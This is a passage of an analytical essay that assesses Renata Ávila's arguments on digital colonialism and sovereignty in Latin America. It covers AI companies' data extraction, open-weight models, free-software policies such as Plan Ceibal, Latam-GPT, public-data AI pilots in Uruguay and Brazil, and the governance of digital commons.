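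Molina-Bailon and Mazziero therefore worry about neglect. They imagine a student in Quito, a lawyer in Lima and a journalist in Salvador, Brazil, who ask a model to explain Latin American inequality. It cites John Rawls, Amartya Sen and Thomas Piketty but leaves out Latin American thinkers such as Raúl Prebisch and Aníbal Quijano. The example is hypothetical, though it would be easy to test. This concern is in tension with Ávila's complaint about extraction, because a model that served speakers of K'iche', a Mayan language, would need much more K'iche' text. A community might therefore want companies to take more of its data, on better terms.

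Ávila's account holds up better for other kinds of AI. Systems that score applicants for benefits, manage delivery workers or identify faces in a crowd learn from records of people and their behaviour, and her 2022 scenario is full of such systems.

User data also supports language models indirectly, through the money it earns. *From open internet to open intelligence*, published by the American think tank Brookings, argues that the companies that grew large by controlling computing power, data and distribution now use the same resources to control AI. A 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of research institutes that advises the G20 governments, likewise begins its account of their dominance with years of collecting and selling personal data. This explanation is convincing for Google and Meta, whose advertising income paid for data centres. It explains less about OpenAI and Anthropic,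 which raised money from investors including Microsoft and Amazon, two companies that made their fortunes largely from software, shopping and cloud services.

Companies can also extract published knowledge. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology for development, reports that AI companies use automated programs to copy material from the open web on a large scale and give nothing in return, while the projects they copy from pay rising server bills. Ávila's foundation, the Open Knowledge Foundation, wrote in November 2026 that "sharing is hard to sustain when the incentive is extraction," and it has taken up the problem in The Sharing Shift, its programme on the future of open knowledge.

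This version of the argument suits language models, but it raises a problem about consent. The Open Knowledge Foundation defines open knowledge as material that people may use and redistribute "without any legal, technological or social restriction", so a company that trains a model on such material is doing what the publisher allowed. The remaining complaint, that the company gives nothing back, is reasonable, but Ávila's definition of digital colonialism depends on the absence of consent. Her argument is stronger for the many websites and books whose authors never gave an open licence.

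### Open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken the last step of the chain, because a government can download a model instead of paying its developer for every use. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's app rose quickly in the App Store rankings about two weeks after the US government announced its plan to ration chips. A government that runs its own copy of a model also has some protection against the suspension of service that Ávila feared in 2018, since the developer cannot switch that copy off.

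Ukraine chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as the basis for its national language model, according to a statement published by the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. In the Ukrainian view, sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer", the part that fits a general model to local needs. A country can do this without training a large model from scratch.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that AI models, unlike ordinary software, need substantial resources before anyone can use them. These include computing power, further training, a working service and oversight, which only a few organisations can currently provide. CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, adds that even open-source models often depend on closed, privately owned systems for hosting and distribution. Lawfare, an American publication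 on law and security, warns that discounted cloud credits can lock users in emerging markets into a platform under US control.

How serious this is depends on the task. The Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Data Editor, a program for cleaning up tables of data, uses small language models that run offline on the user's computer. A ministry could use such models for many office tasks. A chatbot for every pupil in a country would need a data centre, probably a rented one. But a ministry with an open-weight model could move it to a cheaper or domestic host, which would give the ministry more bargaining power than El Salvador has with Google Classroom.

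Carolina Rossini, who directs public interest technology programmes at the University of Massachusetts, made a similar assessment in the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to a summary by UMass (2026), she argued that open-weight models give countries more autonomy than closed ones, but that lasting independence also requires transparency, outside inspection and wider access to computing power. Otherwise a country may just replace one foreign provider with another. Still, relying on a model file it already has is safer for a country than relying on a service. If a Chinese developer refused to release its next model, the old one would slowly fall behind, but public services would keep running.

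This is a reason to treat each part of the chain separately. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out what it depends on at each layer of AI, uses several suppliers and makes sure it can move its data and systems between them. Open-weight models make this much easier at the model layer, but they do little about the shortage of computing power, which is most severe in the countries outside Brazil.

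## Open and public alternatives for Latin America

Ávila's alternatives start from policies that Latin American governments have already tried. In the *Sur* article, she writes that the region took early steps towards digital sovereignty in the 2000s, when several governments told public offices to move to free software. Venezuela's Decree 3.390 of 2004 made free software and open standards the default in public administration. Ecuador issued a similar decree in 2008, and in 2013 Uruguay passed a law and Bolivia issued a decree. She also lists Brazil, from 2004, but she cites a newspaper article and names no law.

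Ávila may understate how early Venezuela's decree was. She says India had required open-source software since 2005, but the news report she cites dates from March 2015, about ten years after the decree.

Free software also helped people whom commercial suppliers had ignored. According to Ávila, Guatemala's Academy of Mayan Languages began adapting free word processors to the country's languages in 2005, starting with K'iche'. Less than a decade later, communities, public bodies and companies had together translated the Firefox browser into more than fifty Indigenous languages. The software's licence let translators do this work without having to persuade a supplier that K'iche' speakers were a profitable market.

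### Results in Brazil and Uruguay

In a 2022 paper, Ávila credits Brazil's move to free software with saving 752 million euros a year in licence fees as of 2006. The figure is an estimate from a 2008 text by Sérgio Amadeu, who had a stake in the result because he had run the federal agency that promoted the policy. It covers only licences, so the net saving could be much smaller after the costs of switching and technical support. Ávila adds that the annual figure would probably have grown more than tenfold if Jair Bolsonaro's government had not ended the effort. That would be over 7.5 billion euros a year, and she bases it only on the growth of digital activity in Brazil.

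Plan Ceibal is better supported by evidence. Uruguay began the programme in 2007, gave every schoolchild and teacher a laptop with free software, and paid for teaching materials and training. Ávila cites a 2022 study by Díaz, Dodel and Meneses, which found that the programme reduced digital inequality in the poorest households over fifteen years and that other household members benefited too.

In *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning* (2014), the economists Gioia de Melo, Alina Machado and Alfonso Miranda found that Plan Ceibal had no effect on maths or reading scores in its first two years. This is compatible with the finding on access, since a family can gain a computer and an internet connection without its children reading any better. Neither finding shows that free software was responsible for closing the gap in access. Laptops with Windows might also have closed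 it, at a higher price and with less freedom to adapt them.

### Why governments changed course

Ávila mainly blames the political turn of the 2010s, since public policies in the region often end when a new government takes office. Citing 2020 data from the security company Kaspersky, she says that fewer than 10 per cent of government operating systems were free software. Kaspersky gathers its data from computers that run its own products, so it may have missed many Linux machines, but a low share is plausible.

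Uruguay does not fit this explanation well. In 2015, under the left-wing Broad Front, Plan Ceibal agreed to use Google's education applications. The Broad Front lost the next election, but the public programme continued under a centre-right president. By then most families with schoolchildren had received a laptop, which probably protected Plan Ceibal better than any party's support.

Ávila had already given a more practical reason in 2018. She admitted that governments and communities struggled to match the speed and quality that users expected from commercial products, and that few people switched unless a law and a proper budget made them. Poorer states also lose skilled engineers to better-paid jobs elsewhere. A decree does not solve these problems. An office worker who finds the free program slower will go back to the old one, and the next minister will have an easy reason to buy it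 again.

### Constitutions, purchasing rules and competition law

Some of Ávila's proposals would make digital policy harder to reverse by writing it into constitutions. She wants constitutions to guarantee state control over critical technology infrastructure and to forbid presidents from signing international commitments that would leave the state unable to enforce rights at home. The limit on presidents directly addresses the problem of trade agreements, but it applies only to future ones and depends on a court willing to strike down a treaty that exporters want. The guarantee of state control is riskier, because "control" could mean that a ministry can move its data to another supplier or that the government may switch off the network during a protest. A constitution would have to distinguish between these powers.

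Requiring open standards in state purchasing is a more modest idea and probably the best one. Ávila proposes that governments require open standards, free software, open hardware and transparent algorithms, at least in what they buy for themselves. She points to Bolivia, where the senator Nélida Sifuentes led the work with advice from Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. If any company can read the format of a ministry's documents, a rival supplier can bid for the next contract without first paying to convert the archive. A ministry can require open formats in a single tender, and the requirement would still be useful if a large company such as Microsoft won the contract.

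The 2022 plan is far larger. Ávila imagines a Latin American cloud, shared education and health platforms, social networks run by universities and cooperatives, and libraries that hold copies of algorithms so that people can check them for discrimination. An agency for South-South technology transfer would put everything it funds into the public domain. Competition authorities would work through a supranational body that identifies monopolies and acts against them across the region. That would help small countries most. Guatemala, for example, passed its first general competition law only in 2024, and a threat to exclude Google from the Guatemalan market alone would put little pressure on the company.

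Ávila says the plan needs unprecedented investment but does not estimate the cost. She considers trade treaties the greatest obstacle and wants the region to renegotiate them as a bloc, with allies in Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

### The elections after 2022

The plan depended on favourable politics. Ávila expected that, if the left won in Brazil, progressive leaders would govern all of the region's most populous countries and large economies by the end of 2022 and be in power together for several years.

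Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva did win in Brazil and took office in January 2023, but Peru's Congress had removed the left-wing president Pedro Castillo a few weeks earlier. In December 2023 Javier Milei, who wanted to shrink the state drastically, became president of Argentina. Left-wing presidents therefore governed Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico at the same time for less than a year. Bolivia elected the centre-right Rodrigo Paz in October 2025, and the conservative José Antonio Kast took office in Chile in March 2026. The left kept Mexico and regained Uruguay in 2024, but the bloc that Ávila had counted on no longer existed.

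Regional cooperation is still possible, since conservative governments also want cheaper software and better terms from suppliers, but a plan should not depend on half a dozen like-minded presidents. Two agencies can start using common file formats and shared code, and can keep using them after either agency's minister leaves.

### Latam-GPT and feminist AI

Publicly funded AI is one of the few parts of the programme that others have tested on a regional scale. In February 2026, Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, presented Latam-GPT, an open language model built with institutions from across Latin America. The project reportedly used more than eight terabytes of regional data and cost about 550,000 dollars, most of it from the development bank CAF and CENIA's own funds. Microsoft plans to spend almost five thousand times that amount on data centres in São Paulo.

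The small budget is encouraging because it suggests that a region can adapt AI to its own needs without a large technology company's money. Yet CENIA developed the first version on Amazon's cloud, so the project gave the region more control over the data and the model than over the computers. The project's value depends on how the model compares with foreign open-weight models of similar size. A fair test would use questions about Latin American law, history and social thought, and would include whether the model mentions Prebisch and Quijano when a student asks about inequality.

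Ávila's own approach to public AI focuses more on who designs it. She co-founded the A+ Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms, which supports feminist AI research in the Global South. Its network includes AymurAI, a program from the Argentine group DataGénero that helps criminal courts anonymise rulings and extract data on gender-based violence. Courts can use this small tool without a regional supercomputer, and researchers get records that were previously hard to find in case files.

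### The pilots in Uruguay and Brazil

The Open Knowledge Foundation works on a similar scale in its AI Learning Labs. With the governments of Uruguay and Brazil, it built a prototype that lets people ask questions about public data in ordinary language and trace the answer to its source (Thaimai, 2026, *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data*). Uruguay's partners were AGESIC, the digital government agency, and the national energy directorate. Brazil's comptroller general tried the system on parliamentary amendments, which legislators use to direct public spending.

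Suppose someone wants to know how much of Uruguay's electricity came from wind last year. (The question is invented, but in Barcelona the foundation did run a live query on Uruguay's energy data.) Normally they would have to find the right file on a government portal and work out what its columns mean. With a system of this kind, they type the question into a chat window. A language model interprets it and requests the relevant records through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The model then writes an answer from those records and links to the dataset.

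The model might still confuse the wind farms' capacity with the electricity they produced, even if the link leads to a genuine government table. It might also copy two numbers correctly but add them wrongly. The guide that came out of the pilots, which the Open Knowledge Foundation's *New Field Guide* (2026) introduces, therefore recommends separating facts from interpretation and checking arithmetic. The guide also discusses the "blank chat" problem, in which people who do not know what a dataset contains may not know what to ask. Participants at the closing event suggested that data catalogues should include sample questions.

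The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) cites research in which more than 30 per cent of answers from leading consumer AI tools named no source, and 72 per cent of the citations they did give were inaccurate. The foundation has announced no comparable figures for its pilots. The public evidence consists of demonstrations and comments from officials. Gabriela Horta of the energy directorate, for example, said that staff never know for certain how their data reaches the public. Putting a few hundred questions with known answers to both the prototype and an ordinary chatbot would show whether the prototype makes fewer errors.

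The system's cost is also uncertain. AI providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a popular service could leave the government with a growing bill from a foreign company. AGESIC's Gustavo Suárez told Thaimai's audience that the challenge was to make the system's use of tokens sustainable. However, AGESIC is testing several language models, and because the connection to the data follows an open standard, it should be able to change models without rebuilding everything, an advantage over the contracts Ávila criticises.

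### Governing public systems as a commons

Ávila has also worked on the rules for such systems. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, in November 2026 she helped close the data governance working group of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Half the group's members came from outside government, which gave people like her unusual access. But its recommendations are not binding, unlike the digital clauses in Guatemala's trade agreement.

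That month the foundation also published *Envisioning Digital Public Infrastructures as Commons*, a white paper by Ávila, Ramya Chandrasekhar, Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay and Andrew Rens. The same four had set out detailed rules two years earlier in a brief for the G20, *Governing Digital Public Infrastructure as a Commons* (Avila, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2024). The brief draws on Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources such as water. Ostrom found that successful commons have clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that rise with the offence, and ways to settle disputes, so open access alone is not enough.

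For digital identity or payments, Ávila and colleagues would require open-source software, free technical standards, published audits and strong protection of personal data. No commercial supplier could have privileged access to the data. Under their rules, a pensioner wrongly rejected by a digital identity system, for example, could complain in person or by telephone. An independent body would hear the dispute, and an official would have both the legal and the technical power to overrule the system's decision.

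These are good rules, and they also apply to new kinds of dependence. India has signed agreements to share its digital identity and payment systems with several countries, and Avila and colleagues warn that people in the receiving countries will have little influence unless somebody deliberately creates a way for them to have it. The rules are weakest on decision-making, because a payment system that has to stop a fraud within minutes can't wait for a public consultation. Avila and colleagues concede that decentralised decisions could cause problems among very diverse populations, and they ask governments to run pilots and compare the results.

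### Can companies take what communities share?

The largest AI companies can also use anything a community shares openly, and they have the most computing power to exploit it. Ávila's colleagues now accept much of this objection. *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, a study by Méndez de Andés and Sonmez for the Open Knowledge Foundation, says that openness "is in crisis" because technology companies extract content regardless of its licence or copyright status. The foundation's *From Open Data to Sustainable Data Commons* adds that many people will no longer share unconditionally after seeing others use their work for purposes they oppose.

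The media theorist Felix Stalder argues in *The Decline of the Digital Commons* (2026) that the idea of the commons was politically ambiguous, which had already let digital capitalism partly absorb the commons in the 2010s, before commercial AI threatened what was left.

The Open Knowledge Foundation runs *The Sharing Shift* with CIS CNRS and promises "enforceable boundaries" that would let people keep sharing without leaving their work open to extraction. The programme combines new licences with technical standards, metadata, social practices and strategic lawsuits. One model is a data licence by Yaniv Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay. Anyone who builds on the data must share the result on the same terms, and both sides must make a privacy pledge.

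Ávila and colleagues point to the GNU General Public License, which has long required companies that distribute modified versions of free programs to share their code. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a modified program usually contains recognisable parts of the original, while a trained model may show little trace of any one dataset. A licence also helps only if the company needed permission to use the data. If companies ignore licences, as Méndez de Andés and Sonmez say, a stricter licence will mostly restrain people who obey the rules, including small universities that cannot afford a lawyer. The lawsuits and technical limits are therefore more important than the licence's wording.

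In *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026), the foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation ask governments to support and protect open knowledge systems much as they do water or electricity. Public funding would help projects cope with the cost of AI companies' automated copying, but taxpayers would then be paying to serve those companies unless the funding came with limits on heavy commercial use.

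State support has its own risks. In *Openness & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the education technologist Stephen Downes quotes a warning from Anna Tumadóttir, the head of Creative Commons, that open projects can come to depend on philanthropy or on one government's priorities. An American donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supported the AI Learning Labs pilots. Downes prefers public enterprise because citizens can replace bad managers, but in Latin America's free software programmes, new governments replaced good managers too.

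### Sovereignty and repressive governments

Digital sovereignty can also strengthen governments that abuse their own citizens. Ávila Pinto's examples of states that turned to free software include Venezuela, Cuba and Russia. She explains that Cuba built its operating system partly to control its own systems, and that Russia wanted to reduce the effect of sanctions. Both reasons make sense for a government, but she does not ask in that passage what those governments might do to their critics with the control they gained.

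Free software offers citizens limited protection here because its licences give rights to people who receive a copy of the program. A police force that modifies a free program for its own use, for example, generally does not have to publish the changes.

Parminder Singh raises a related objection in *Wege zur gemeinwohlorientierten, gerechten und selbstbestimmten Gestaltung digitaler Infrastrukturen*, a study of European infrastructure. He argues that digital sovereignty reproduces existing power structures when it returns central control to states or domestic companies. He prefers "digital self-determination", which would spread control among many groups. Ávila is close to this position when she writes about municipalities, cooperatives and Indigenous peoples, but she also calls for constitutions to guarantee state control.

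Ávila attaches conditions to these alternatives. In 2018 she called for human rights standards in technical protocols, and her 2022 plan would ban facial recognition, regulate surveillance strictly and make public algorithms fully auditable. States would have to consult Indigenous peoples on digital decisions that affect them. The inter-American human rights system would guide every platform and service in the region.

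This safeguard is hard to enforce, and it is weakest where people need it most, since Cuba never joined the American Convention on Human Rights and Venezuela's government withdrew from it in 2013. Funding conditions might work better than law. A regional technology fund could refuse to pay for a system until independent auditors had examined it and citizens had a way to challenge its decisions. Ávila wants funding free of the Global North's conditions on design, but Latin American countries could set these audit and appeal requirements themselves, and a government that refused them would have to pay for its system alone.
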